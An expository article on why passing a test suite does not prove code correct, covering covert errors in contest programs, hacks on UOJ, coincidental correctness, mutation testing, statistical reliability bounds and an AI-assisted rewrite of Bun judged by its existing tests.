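# Overt and Covert Errors in Code: Why Passing a Test Suite Does Not Establish Correctness

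## What a test suite decides and what it leaves open

A program is correct when it does what its specification requires on every input the specification allows. A test suite checks this on a sample of those inputs. It consists of the sample and a way to decide whether the program's behaviour on each input is right, and the program passes if its behaviour is right on all of them. Teachers grade exercises with test suites, software companies run them before they release a change, and many benchmarks that rank AI models by their ability to write code count the programs that pass.

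Passing a test suite does not establish that a program is correct, because the suite usually leaves out almost all possible inputs. People who work with tests agree on this but differ over what to do about it. Some hold that a good suite is enough for practical purposes, some start trying to break the program once it passes, and some accept only a mathematical proof. Much of the evidence comes from programming contests, where many people write programs for the same precisely stated problem and a machine grades them all.

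### Specifications, oracles and judges

In a contest, the specification is the problem statement. It describes the input format, the constraints on the input values, and what the program must print. "Chip Exchange", an entry-level problem from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), starts with A chips of one type and B chips of another, where A and B are each between 0 and one billion. An input with A = −1 is illegal, and a program may do anything with it. The statement also sets a time limit of 2 seconds and a memory limit of 256 megabytes.

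Testers call the means of deciding whether a program's output is right an oracle. Contest organisers commonly use a reference solution, a program they trust, and compare its output with that of the program under test. Plain comparison works when only one output is right, but many problems allow several. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Problem Solving*, give the example of a task that asks for a graph with certain connections, where two programs can print different graphs and both be right. For such problems the organisers write a checker, a small program that tests whether the output has the required properties. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, had to write checkers for six of the 39 problems from USACO's 2026 contests when they prepared them for automatic judging.

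An online judge compiles a submitted program, runs it on hidden tests under the time and memory limits, and returns a verdict. "Accepted" means that the program passed every test. "Wrong answer" means that it finished but printed something the oracle rejects. "Time limit exceeded" and "memory limit exceeded" mean that it used more time or memory than allowed. "Runtime error" means that it crashed, for instance by dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. "Compile error" means that the code failed to compile and so never ran.

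Verdicts and scoring differ between judges. Luogu, a Chinese online judge, has further verdicts for excessive output and for partly correct programs. USACO's *Final Results* (2025) use one mark for both crashes and excessive memory use, and give a separate result for each test, so a contestant can earn partial credit. The rules of the Universal Cup, a team contest, allow only acceptance or rejection, but add a "Judgement Failed" verdict for when the judge itself is broken.

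A failure verdict often reports only one of several symptoms. Deng and colleagues note that the type of failure depends on the first test the program fails, and that the program may have other faults. An Accepted verdict covers only the tests on file. *USACO Judge*, the dataset that Deng and colleagues built from the 2026 problems, lists between 10 and 20 official tests for each problem. Chip Exchange has ten. Each test file may contain up to 10,000 cases, so the whole suite can cover at most 100,000, while A and B alone can take more than 10¹⁸ pairs of values. Problem setters choose their tests with care, and a few good tests can catch many mistakes, but the setters still have to guess which mistakes people will make.

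### Overt and covert errors

The benchmark UOJ-Bench measures how well AI models find and repair errors in programs. Xu and colleagues built it from programs they collected from the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a community-run judge in China. They call an error overt if the standard test cases can expose it, and covert if they cannot, so that the judge lets it through.

Sets make the distinction exact. Let D be all the legal inputs for a problem. Each program has a failure set F, which contains every input in D on which the program breaks the specification. The test suite T is a finite selection from D. Then:

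- if F is empty, the program is correct;
- if T and F have at least one input in common (T ∩ F ≠ ∅), the program has an overt error;
- if F is not empty but T contains none of it (F ≠ ∅ and T ∩ F = ∅), the error is covert.

An Accepted verdict means that T ∩ F = ∅, which is true in both the first case and the third, so the verdict can't distinguish them. A program can also contain several faults, each causing its own part of F. The definitions then apply to each fault separately, and an author who repairs an overt error may still have a covert one left.

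The definitions take for granted that a program behaves the same way each time it runs on the same input. Programs that draw random numbers strain that assumption, and so do programs that finish very close to the time limit. Xu and colleagues left out problems that rely heavily on randomised algorithms, and they dropped old submissions that had once run out of time but now pass on UOJ's faster machines. Deng and colleagues ran each accepted program in their dataset several times, to catch verdicts that changed from one run to the next. (Whether an input on which a program is merely slow belongs in F at all is a matter of dispute; a contest statement that includes a time limit puts it there.)

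An error is covert only relative to a particular test suite. Adding one input from F to T makes the error overt without any change to the program. An error can therefore be covert on one site and overt on another that hosts the same problem with different tests. Luogu's help page links to an answer for users who wonder why a program that passed elsewhere fails there. Different tests are one possible reason, as are differences in compilers and settings. The definitions also don't depend on how subtle an error is or how large its failure set is. Some covert errors take an expert to understand, while others are slips that a beginner could follow once shown the line.

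Any count of covert errors therefore depends on the test suite used, because a weak suite misses many ordinary mistakes that a strong one would catch.

### How a hack turns a covert error into an overt one

UOJ has a procedure for exposing errors that a test suite missed. Its users can read each other's submissions, and on most problems they can "hack" a program that has already passed by submitting one input file that they expect it to fail on. According to Xu and colleagues and Deng and colleagues, the procedure works as follows.

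1. The attacker picks an accepted program and submits the input file.
2. A validator, a program written for that problem, checks whether the input obeys every constraint in the statement. If it does not, the hack fails.
3. UOJ runs the reference solution on the input to obtain the expected output.
4. UOJ runs the target program on the same input, under the problem's time and memory limits.
5. If the target crashes or exceeds a limit, the hack succeeds. If it finishes normally, UOJ compares its output with the expected one, using the problem's checker where several outputs are right. The hack succeeds if the target's output is not acceptable.
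6. After a success, UOJ adds the input to a collection called the Extra Tests, which it keeps apart from the standard tests.
7. UOJ then re-judges every program that holds a full score on that problem.

In the notation above, the validator establishes that the input belongs to D, and the next three steps establish that it belongs to F. Without the validator, an attacker could break almost any program, for instance by entering a negative number where the problem statement specifies a positive one. The last two steps enlarge the suite and apply it to everyone's programs, so a single hack can remove the full score from many programs with the same mistake. Xu and colleagues counted 2,193 successful hacks by human users in UOJ's records. UOJ stores the extra tests separately, so they could still tell which errors the standard tests had missed, long after the hacks had made those errors overt for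 every later submission.

When the reference solution and the target program disagree on an input, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. The reference solution is treated as correct, and this is the procedure's weak point. If the reference solution breaks on a new input, most of the accepted programs typically fail too. Xu and colleagues report that UOJ flags such cases and that its administrators then intervene manually. If the reference solution and the target give the same wrong answer, however, the comparison finds no difference, and a correct hack is recorded as a failure.

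UOJ typically disables hacks on problems where the inputs are purely random, or where checking an input against the constraints would take too much computation. On those problems, hacks cannot expose covert errors.

### A program that passed every official test

An example from the USACO problem "Min Max Subarrays II" (Platinum division, third contest of 2026) shows how small a covert error can be. The input gives the length of an array and a list of constraints, each fixing the smallest or largest value over a range of positions. The program must print an array that satisfies all the constraints, or −1 if no such array exists. More than one array may be correct, so the problem needs a checker.

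One submission scored 100 out of 100 on the official tests. It keeps a table called `K_min`, which stores for each position the lower bound that the constraints impose there. The table starts out filled with zeros. Further on, the program goes through the positions and handles those that have a bound:

```
vector<long long> K_min(N + 1, 0);
...
if (K_min[j] != 0) { ... }
```

The second line uses zero as a sentinel, a special value that means "no constraint recorded here". But the problem statement also allows zero as a real bound. Recording a constraint with that bound leaves the table unchanged, so the program skips the position as if the constraint did not exist.

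Deng and colleagues publish an input of 14 bytes, line breaks included, that exposes the mistake. Their AI model Arbiter found it.

```
1
1 1
1 1 1 0
```

The input describes an array of length one, and the only constraint is that the smallest value from position 1 to position 1 must be 0. The array [0] satisfies this, but the submission incorrectly prints −1, the output for cases with no valid array.

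Deng and colleagues put the case through the same kind of check as a hack, using their own copy of the UOJ software and a validator they had written for the problem. The validator accepted the input, because a length of one, a single constraint and a bound of zero are all legal. A valid array exists, so the submission's answer of −1 was wrong. This one input shows that F is not empty, so the submission is incorrect despite its full score.

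The full score also implies that each official test either contained no minimum constraint of zero or contained one that the program could drop and still print an acceptable answer. Dropping a constraint does no harm when the array that the program builds happens to satisfy it anyway, so a suite might include zeros and still miss the error. To expose the error, a test must execute the faulty line and also make the fault change the verdict. If USACO added the 14-byte file to its tests, the same line would become an overt error and the submission would lose its full score.

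### False acceptance and false rejection

A test suite can wrongly accept an incorrect program, as happened with the USACO submission, or wrongly reject a correct one. These errors are called false acceptance and false rejection, and here a program is correct if it meets the specification. Deng and colleagues use the online judge's verdict as the standard instead, so they count a false acceptance when their model approves a program that the judge rejects. The judge's own Accepted verdict may be false when measured against the specification.

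The two mistakes have different causes. If every test in T is a legal input and the oracle is right about each one, then any test a program fails belongs to F, so F is not empty and the program is incorrect. False rejection is therefore impossible unless there is a defect in the suite or the machinery around it, such as an input that violates the constraints, a wrong expected output, a comparison that accepts only one answer where the statement allows several, or an overloaded machine that pushes a correct program past the time limit. A person who finds the defect can repair it.

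A test suite with only legal tests and correct expected outputs will still falsely accept an incorrect program whenever the program's failure set lies outside T. Adding tests makes false acceptance less likely, but can rule it out only if the tests cover every legal input or there is an argument that the tested inputs stand in for all the rest.

Evidence that a program is incorrect is easier to find than evidence that it is correct. Deng and colleagues therefore count a program that passed the official tests as incorrect if it fails on a validated counterexample, but they do not treat a search that finds no counterexample as proof that the program is correct.

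## Why some errors survive a test suite

A line of code can be wrong and still cause no failure on most of the inputs that execute it. Testing researchers call such a mistake in the code a fault. After a fault is executed, several things must happen before a test fails, and the error stays covert if no test in the suite makes all of them happen.

### Four conditions for a failed test

Voas (1992), in *PIE*, described a way to estimate how easily a program's faults show themselves, and named it after three events: propagation, infection and execution. Ammann and Offutt, in *Introduction to Software Testing*, a textbook now in its second edition, work with a similar model. Johnson-Matthews (2024), in *Model-driven Test Design*, a set of lecture slides on the book's second chapter, gives it four conditions:

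1. **Reachability:** the test runs the faulty code.
2. **Infection:** the program's state becomes incorrect, for instance because a variable now holds a wrong value.
3. **Propagation:** the incorrect state makes some part of the output or final state incorrect.
4. **Revealability:** the tester, or the oracle in an automated suite, looks at a part that is incorrect.

If any of these does not happen, the test passes. Many teams aim for tests that run every line of a program, but this guarantees only reachability.

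Voas and Miller explain in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* how PIE estimates how often execution, infection, and propagation occur. To estimate execution, the tool runs the program on random inputs and counts how often a given line runs. To estimate infection, it alters the line slightly and counts how often this changes the program's state. To estimate propagation, it stops the program just after the line, overwrites a variable with a random value, lets the program continue, and counts how often the output changes.

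The chance that a random input produces a wrong output is the product of the three probabilities, each conditional on the previous step. Suppose a line runs on half of all inputs, a fault there corrupts the state in 34.5% of those runs, and 30% of the corrupted states affect the output. A random input exposes the fault with probability 0.5 × 0.345 × 0.3, or about 5%, so a set of twenty random tests misses it about a third of the time. PIE's figures come from artificial alterations, so their accuracy for real faults depends on how closely those alterations resemble programmers' mistakes.

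### A fault that full coverage misses

The following C++ fragment answers two types of query about integers a and b, both from 0 to m − 1. The correct answer to type 1 is the difference a − b modulo m, which must be in the same range. The correct answer to type 2 is the square of that difference, also modulo m.

```
int d = (a - b) % m;
if (type == 1) cout << d;
else           cout << d * d % m;
```

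The first line is faulty. When a is less than b, the remainder in C++ comes out negative, so d is too small by m. The usual repair is to write `(a - b + m) % m`, a change so common that Xu and colleagues suspect AI models of making it by reflex. Here are four tests with m = 7:

| Type | a | b | d in the program | Correct d | Printed | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
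| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 5 | −2 | 5 |

The tests with a = 5 and a = 6 together run every line, and both pass. They execute the faulty code, but the program's state stays correct because a is larger than b in both tests.

The type 2 query with a = 3 and b = 5 does infect the state, since d is −2 when it should be 5. But their squares, 4 and 25, both leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The same happens for every such pair, because if the correct value is d, the program squares d − m instead, and (d − m)² = d² − 2dm + m² differs from d² by a multiple of m. Voas and Miller say that in such cases the program has cancelled the wrong state.

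Only the type 1 query with a = 3 and b = 5 prints a wrong number, and the test catches it only if the oracle rejects that number. A checker that tested only whether the printed number differs from a − b by a multiple of 7 would wrongly accept −2.

If the program answered only type 2 queries, the odd first line would never change an output, so the failure set would be empty and the program would be correct. A fault whose effect the program sometimes cancels becomes a covert error only if the wrong value affects the output for another legal input.

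The failure set here is large. When m = 7, a type 1 query fails for 21 of the 49 pairs of a and b. Ten pairs picked at random would have about a 0.4% chance of all missing the fault. The fault survives only if whoever wrote the type 1 tests always put the larger number first, as people tend to do when they think of subtraction.

### Coincidental correctness

Researchers call it coincidental correctness when a test runs faulty code but the output is still right. In *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018) call it weak if the program's state never became incorrect and strong if it did.

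They measured both in Defects4J, a collection of 395 real bugs from six Java libraries, each with its fix and a suite of tests. At each bug they inserted two checks by hand, one to record whether a test reached the bug and one to record whether the program's state then differed from what the fixed code would have produced. For every failing test, they found about 60 passing tests that had reached the bug and about 38 that had corrupted the state. All the bugs in Defects4J have tests that expose them, so these are overt errors, and the ratios don't measure how many bugs stay covert. But they show that a test can easily run a real bug, and even corrupt the program's state, without failing.

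Where the wrong state disappears matters for choosing tests. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs with Real Faults* (2020) separates three cases: the corruption may vanish before the faulty method returns, fail to show outside the method, or fail to show in the output of the whole system. Abou Assi and colleagues checked where the corruption vanished in two further Java programs, and in every case they observed, it vanished after the program had left the faulty method. They also found coincidental correctness at all levels of testing, but more of it in tests that exercise large parts of a program than in tests of small units. Contest tests belong to the first group because each one runs the whole program.

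Errors can disappear before they reach the output because operations lose information. Voas and Miller measure this loss by the ratio of an operation's possible inputs to its possible outputs. Squaring modulo 7 turns seven possible values into four, so different values of d often give the same result. They give the remainder operation as a typical example when the first number is much larger than the second. A program that prints only "yes" or "no" loses still more information. In Defects4J, the coincidentally correct runs took longer paths from the bug to the output than the failing runs did, with more conditions, multiplications, divisions and remainders. Voas and Miller advise programmers to let modules return more of their internal state, though they admit this contradicts the usual advice to hide it. *Dynamic Impact Analysis*, a dissertation on how errors spread through a program, concludes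 that propagation is important and takes a tester a lot of effort to achieve.

Taking a maximum also loses information. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) describes a program that AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, had accepted. The program looks for the longest repeat in a string by filling a table row by row and keeping the largest value so far, but its code for the first row omits the step that updates this maximum. On most strings, a later row contains a repeat at least as long, so the omission makes no difference. On the string "aa", the only repeat is in the first row, so the program prints 0 instead of 1.

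### Mistakes that lead to covert errors

UOJ-Bench contains 216 pairs of programs. The first program in each pair has a covert error, and the second is a later version by the same author that passed every test, including the successful hacks. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the pairs into three classes.

**Corner case errors** appear only at the edges of what the problem statement allows: the smallest and largest inputs, values that overflow, and divisions by zero. In another of Xie and colleagues' AtCoder cases, the program creates a table with n entries, numbered from 0 to n − 1, and then writes to entries up to k + 1. This works unless k equals n − 1, its largest legal value, in which case the program writes past the end of the table. The input "3 2 2" crashes it.

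**Careless errors** are slips such as a wrong variable name, an array left uncleared between test cases, or a number type that is too narrow. A standard 32-bit integer holds values up to 2,147,483,647, so a program that squares a number in that type gives a wrong result for any number above 46,340. For example, 50,000 squared typically comes out as −1,794,967,296. If the problem statement allows values up to 100,000 but no test goes above 40,000, every test will run the faulty line without producing a wrong value.

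**Wrong-but-works algorithms** rely on a false assumption but give the right answer most of the time. One example tries to pay an amount with as few coins as possible by always taking the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, it works for every amount from 1 to 10 except 6 and 10. For 6, it pays 4 + 1 + 1 instead of 3 + 3. With coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25, it always works, so a tester who used only these American coins would not find the error.

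The boundaries between these classes are loose. The instructions to GPT-5 list overflow as a corner case and an integer type that is too narrow as carelessness, though such a type often causes overflow. Xu and colleagues checked by hand all the pairs the model had labelled wrong-but-works and all those it had discarded because neither version was right, and they agreed with every label. They report no such check for the other two classes. They also kept only pairs whose two versions were at least 95% alike, which favours small slips over errors that required a new algorithm.

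Xie and colleagues had a model label the errors in 589 faulty programs that AtCoder had accepted. The most common labels were a missing special case (97 programs), a wrong greedy method like the one with the coins (73), counting one too many or too few (64) and integer overflow (62). When a different model relabelled a sample of 60, it agreed with only 43% of the labels, so the exact counts are unreliable. But the labels are spread widely enough that one kind of mistake probably doesn't account for most covert errors.

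### Gaps in the suite

Whether any of these mistakes stays covert also depends on what the suite's author thought of. Some requirements get no test at all. A third AtCoder program counts certain divisors and includes a value that the problem statement rules out. For the input 3 it prints 3 where the answer is 2. AtCoder accepted it, so the official tests contained no input on which that rule changed the program's answer. Where a programmer has left out a requirement altogether, there may not even be a faulty line to reach, and a list of the lines that the tests ran will show nothing missing. (Likewise, a suite of small inputs leaves the time limit untested.)

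Other errors survive because nobody checks the part of the result that is wrong. This is rare in programming contests unless the checker is too lenient, because the judge examines everything the program prints. In ordinary software, whoever writes a test decides which results to compare. If a function returns the right total but saves a wrong record to a file, a test that checks only the total will pass.

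### An error that a strong model could not expose

The rarest failures occur only when an input satisfies an exact equation inside the program. Xu and colleagues describe one in a program that a UOJ user broke with hack number 11445. The problem concerns a graph and asks for calculations modulo the prime 998,244,353, where every multiple of the prime counts as zero and division works for every divisor except zero.

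To save time, the program merges many edges of the graph into one. For each merged edge it stores two running values and later divides one by the other to get the edge's weight. The code doesn't handle a zero divisor. This case is easy to overlook because the divisor counts as zero whenever a large number built up from many edges is a multiple of 998,244,353. If such divisors behaved like random numbers, about one in a billion would be zero, and a test with 100,000 merged edges would trigger the error about once in 10,000 tries. Random tests are therefore very unlikely to find the error. The usual edge-case tests are also unlikely to find it, because nothing about the input looks extreme.

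Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model in most of Xu and colleagues' tests, failed to break this program in 100 independent attempts. With up to 100 attempts per program, it broke 93 of a sample of 100 programs that had passed UOJ's standard tests, so this program was unusually hard to break even among those with covert errors. Xu and colleagues say the model failed because few inputs expose the bug, and those inputs depend strongly on how the program merges edges. A UOJ user nevertheless found one.

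### How large the breaking inputs are

Most covert errors don't require such contrived inputs to expose them. The AtCoder programs above fail on inputs of a few characters, and the USACO program that treated zero as "no constraint" fails on a 14-byte input. Deng and colleagues recorded the sizes of the inputs their model Arbiter generated to try to break programs. Depending on the set of programs, 65.6% to 89.0% of the legal inputs were smaller than one kilobyte, and 7.0% to 23.9% were at least one megabyte.

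These shares include legal inputs that did not break their target, but most of the successful ones must also have been small. On the UOJ programs with covert errors, 69.3% of Arbiter's legal inputs were under a kilobyte, and about 70% of all its legal inputs broke their target. Even if every unsuccessful input had been under a kilobyte, more than half of the successful ones would have been too. The figures cover only the errors that Arbiter exposed, and those it missed may need larger inputs.

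A small input can still be hard to find, since there are far more possible files of even 100 bytes than anyone could try. An adversarial input is one that someone chose to break a program. Choosing one often means reading the program first, as Arbiter does and UOJ's users can, and a bug like the zero divisor would be hard to find otherwise. But Xie and colleagues' models were given only the problem statement and one correct solution, and they still produced inputs that broke programs they had not been shown. Knowing the mistakes that programmers tend to make on a given problem is enough to find many covert errors.

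## The case for accepting code that passes its tests

People who accept code because it passed its tests generally know that tests miss some errors. They argue that the errors a good suite misses seldom matter in use, and that few other checks give as much assurance for the money.

Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the mathematical study of program correctness, saw a good deal of evidence for this view. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), he wrote that the problem of correctness had "turned out to be far less serious than predicted". He recalled that twenty years earlier it had been reasonable to expect unreliable components to limit the size of software. By 1996, telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code and received thousands of updates a year, though hardly anyone had proved any of it correct. One analysis reliably attributed several thousand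 deaths to dependence on computers, but only about ten of them to software errors.

### When a passed test set would prove a program correct

In theory, a finite set of tests can prove a program correct. In *Toward a theory of test data selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved a theorem about selection criteria, which are rules for deciding which sets of inputs are adequate. A criterion is reliable for a program if the program passes either all the test sets that satisfy the criterion or none of them. It is valid if at least one of those sets exposes an error whenever the program has one. If a criterion has both properties and the program passes one set that satisfies it, the program is correct. If the program had an error, it would fail at least one such set, by validity, and therefore all of them, by reliability.

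The C++ fragment from the previous section gives a wrong answer to every type 1 query where a is less than b. For this program, the criterion "include a type 1 query with a less than b" is both reliable and valid, because every test set that satisfies it exposes the fault. "Run every line" is valid but unreliable, because only some of the test sets that satisfy it expose the fault.

A tester can't tell that the first criterion is the good one without knowing where the fragment fails. Goodenough and Gerhart acknowledge that the theorem is useful in practice only if the tester can show that a test is reliable, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

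Mutation testing is meant to support a weaker conclusion. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) wanted a passed test to mean that the program is either correct or "pathological", meaning that its author was not a competent programmer who understood the task well. They assume that a competent programmer writes either a correct program or one close to a correct program, which they call the competent programmer hypothesis.

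The tester lists the programs close to the one under test, then looks for a set of test inputs. The program under test must give the right answer on all of them, and every listed program that behaves differently from it must give a different answer on at least one. That different answer is wrong, so all of those listed programs are incorrect. Therefore, if the program under test or any program on the list is correct, the program under test must be correct.

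The full list is usually too long to check, so testers use mutants, which are copies of the program with one small change, such as `<` replaced by `<=`. A test kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original's. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills, usually leaving out those that behave exactly like the original. Testers then rely on the coupling effect. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (Demillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) uses this term to mean that, in many cases, tests that uncover simple errors are "also effective in uncovering much more complex errors".

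Budd and colleagues proved that this works for some simple classes of program. One is the decision table, a list of rules that each match a pattern of yes/no conditions and trigger actions. With n conditions and m rules, at most 2nm tests are enough to kill all the mutants, and under certain assumptions those tests also rule out every other table with the same conditions and actions. A table with 20 conditions and 10 rules needs at most 400 tests, while trying every combination of conditions would take 1,048,576.

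One of the assumptions is that no two rules trigger the same actions, and Budd and colleagues show what can go wrong without it by comparing two tables with four conditions. The first table acts when the answers to conditions 1 and 3 match, and the second acts when the answers to 2 and 4 match. The tables agree on eight of the 16 possible inputs, and those eight are enough to kill every mutant of the first table. If a programmer wrote the first table when the task called for the second, it could therefore pass a suite with a perfect mutation score and still be wrong on half of all inputs.

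Many covert errors in contest programs fit the competent programmer hypothesis. An integer type that is too narrow, for instance, can be corrected by changing one word. The program that always takes the largest coin doesn't fit, because no small change turns it into a correct algorithm. Such wrong greedy methods are common among accepted contest programs, so a suite that kills every mutant may still miss a common kind of error.

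### What a clean run of random tests shows

The statistical argument for testing needs no assumption about how programmers make mistakes. Suppose a program fails with probability p on an input drawn at random from real use. It then passes n independent draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A long run of passes is unlikely if p is large, so a tester who sees one can rule out large values of p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95 percent confidence:

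p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. It is 5.8 percent after 50 passes with no failures, and 0.1 percent after 3,000. A program that fails more often than the bound would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing all n tests.

The formula does not include the number of legal inputs, so Chip Exchange, the contest problem with more than 10¹⁸ possible pairs of values, needs no more random tests for a given bound than a problem with a thousand inputs. This is the best answer to the complaint that a suite covers almost none of the possible inputs. A tester who only wants to know how often the program will fail in use needs a fair sample, which can be small.

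However, the sample must be fair and the oracle must be right. Hand-picked tests do not qualify. They may be harder than typical inputs, as good contest tests are, but the formula does not account for difficulty. The bound also does not hold if a programmer keeps repairing the program until it passes the same 3,000 tests. In the extreme case, a program could store the 3,000 expected answers and fail on every other input. Hoare recommended designing many more tests than anyone will have time to run and choosing among them at random at the last minute, so that programmers under pressure cannot fit the program to the tests.

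Even a small upper limit on the failure rate may allow many failures. A service that handles a million requests a day could fail on a thousand of them and still be within a limit of 0.1 percent.

### Errors that hardly ever cause trouble

Hoare attributed the reliability of real software to how people use it. He observed that even general-purpose programs are used in "highly stereotyped ways" that exercise only a tiny proportion of the possible paths through the code. The first tests and the first customers explore most of the paths that people use. After programmers remove the errors there, customers reach new paths only slowly, and reports of new errors fall to a low and almost constant rate.

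Hoare compared the errors to two kinds of mosquito. People soon swat the vicious kind because it bites immediately, but they can live with a large swarm of the gentle kind because it hardly ever bites. He considered a mature system in which users find a hundred new errors a year, each likely to recur only about once in 5,000 years. By a crude extrapolation, the code must contain about half a million such errors. If programmers corrected every error as users found it and introduced no new ones, they would need a thousand years to reduce the error rate by 20 percent. Hoare concluded that, past a certain stage, both customer and supplier are better off leaving such errors alone.

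This is the strongest defence of accepting code that passes its tests, because it explains why covert errors do little harm even though they are numerous. But Hoare called the division of errors into two populations a conjecture and suggested that researchers check it. He also noted that the error rate often rises again with a new version of a system.

The argument also depends on nobody deliberately looking for covert errors. By the rough estimate in the previous section, the program with the zero-divisor bug would pass 3,000 large random tests about three times out of four, yet a UOJ user broke it with a single file. The statistical bound limits how often an ordinary user will hit an error, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses the input and, after finding one that fails, can reuse it to cause the failure every time.

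### Testing the method as well as the product

Hoare took a second argument from factories. A manufacturer who finds a faulty product mends it and also looks for the cause in the production line. Hoare argued that program tests should likewise check the methods and the people that produce the code. If a team designs severe tests in advance and the program passes all of them the first time, it is, in his words, "almost unbelievable" that the methods have an inherent defect.

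The inference is weaker if the team corrects each error and reruns the tests, as most programmers do. Hoare accepted that this kind of debugging works, and used the mosquitoes to explain why. But a pass after many repairs is mainly evidence that the final program works on those tests, and weaker evidence of how the programmers handled everything the tests left out.

### Failure rates too low to measure

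For some software, even a very small failure rate is too high. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. This requires a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy under real conditions would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

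The 3/n rule leads to the same conclusion. Flight control systems take about ten or more inputs a second, so Butler and Finelli calculate that the probability of failure per input must be below 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. To support that figure with 95 percent confidence, a tester would need to run about 10¹⁵ inputs without a failure, which would take about 3.4 million years at ten inputs a second.

Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which use the failure rate after each repair to predict the rate after the next. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. They calculated that if the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

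The obstacle is smaller for a program that runs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same ten-hour requirement drops to 1.32 years. Butler and Finelli add that the real figure would be higher, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and checking the answers also takes time. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

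A modest level of reliability may be enough for most programs. A tester can run 3,000 tests of a short function in minutes, and all of the function's users may be satisfied with a failure rate below 0.1 percent. The argument for accepting code that passes its tests fails for an aircraft's controls because testing cannot show that such a system is safe enough, even if it is.

### A million lines judged by an existing suite

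A rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside a web browser, shows how far developers now rely on tests. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, using a pre-release version of Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig, and the change added more than a million lines, far more than one person could review closely in that time.

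Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and check its behavior from the outside, so they worked on both the old version and the new one. On Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests, which make 1,386,826 separate checks. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and some of them fixed the failures the tests exposed. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner checked by hand that the tests were really running, and merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted tests.

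It mattered that the tests were repeatable. Bun's servers ran them on 135 successive builds of the new code and applied the same standard each time. By contrast, every review by a language model costs money, and the model may judge the same code differently from one review to the next.

Tests were only part of the evidence. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled and looked plausible but freed a block of memory immediately after passing it to a library that would use it later. When the model repeatedly made the same kind of mistake, Sumner changed the instructions for all the copies instead of fixing the code by hand, much as Hoare's manufacturer would adjust the production line. Even with every test passing, Sumner was "not yet confident enough to release it".

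The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. The team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently:

- Zig runs the expression inside an `assert` in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` disappears from release builds, and in one place it took with it a call that did necessary work. Debug builds behaved correctly, so testing those could not expose the error.
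- A certain kind of text file crashed Bun if it had an odd number of bytes after its opening marker. The Zig version had ignored the last byte.
- A placeholder value reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

These were covert errors relative to one of the larger test suites in use, and they resemble the corner cases in contest programs. At least one test also failed for a bad reason. It passed only if Bun reported an error on data nested 25,000 levels deep, but the Rust version used less memory per level and read the data successfully.

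Supporters of testing can point out that 19 is a small number for a million new lines. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that still occur in the last Zig release, even though the team had run the suite on every change to the Zig code. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June 2026, and Sumner says "barely anyone noticed" apart from a faster start on Linux. Willison (2026) searched the installed program, found the names of 563 Rust source files, and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices.

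The count of 19 includes only regressions found so far. After the merge, the team put Bun through 11 rounds of security review and began fuzzing its parsers, feeding them large numbers of automatically generated inputs. A hundred billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes. That small number fits Hoare's picture of rare errors, but fuzzers are designed to produce strange inputs, so the number doesn't measure how often ordinary users would have seen a failure.

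Other projects have chosen what to port partly based on which tests were available. The Ladybird web browser's developers also used AI to move code to Rust. Willison quotes them as saying they started with the JavaScript engine because its main parts are fairly self-contained and already have extensive tests.

### Whether scores can vouch for AI-written tests

Many projects have no such suite, and developers increasingly ask AI models to write one. They then need to check whether the tests are good. The usual measures are the mutation score and coverage, which is the share of the code that the tests run. Statement coverage counts statements, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so a test that only takes the "yes" side of an `if` covers one of its two branches.

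Hoare gave a practical reason to want high test coverage. Existing suites for large systems reportedly ran less than 30 percent of the code, and when testers extended their tests to the rest, they kept finding errors "right up to the last line tested". Later studies, mostly of tests written by people, found that larger suites have higher coverage and catch more bugs, but that among suites of equal size the link between coverage and bugs caught largely disappeared.

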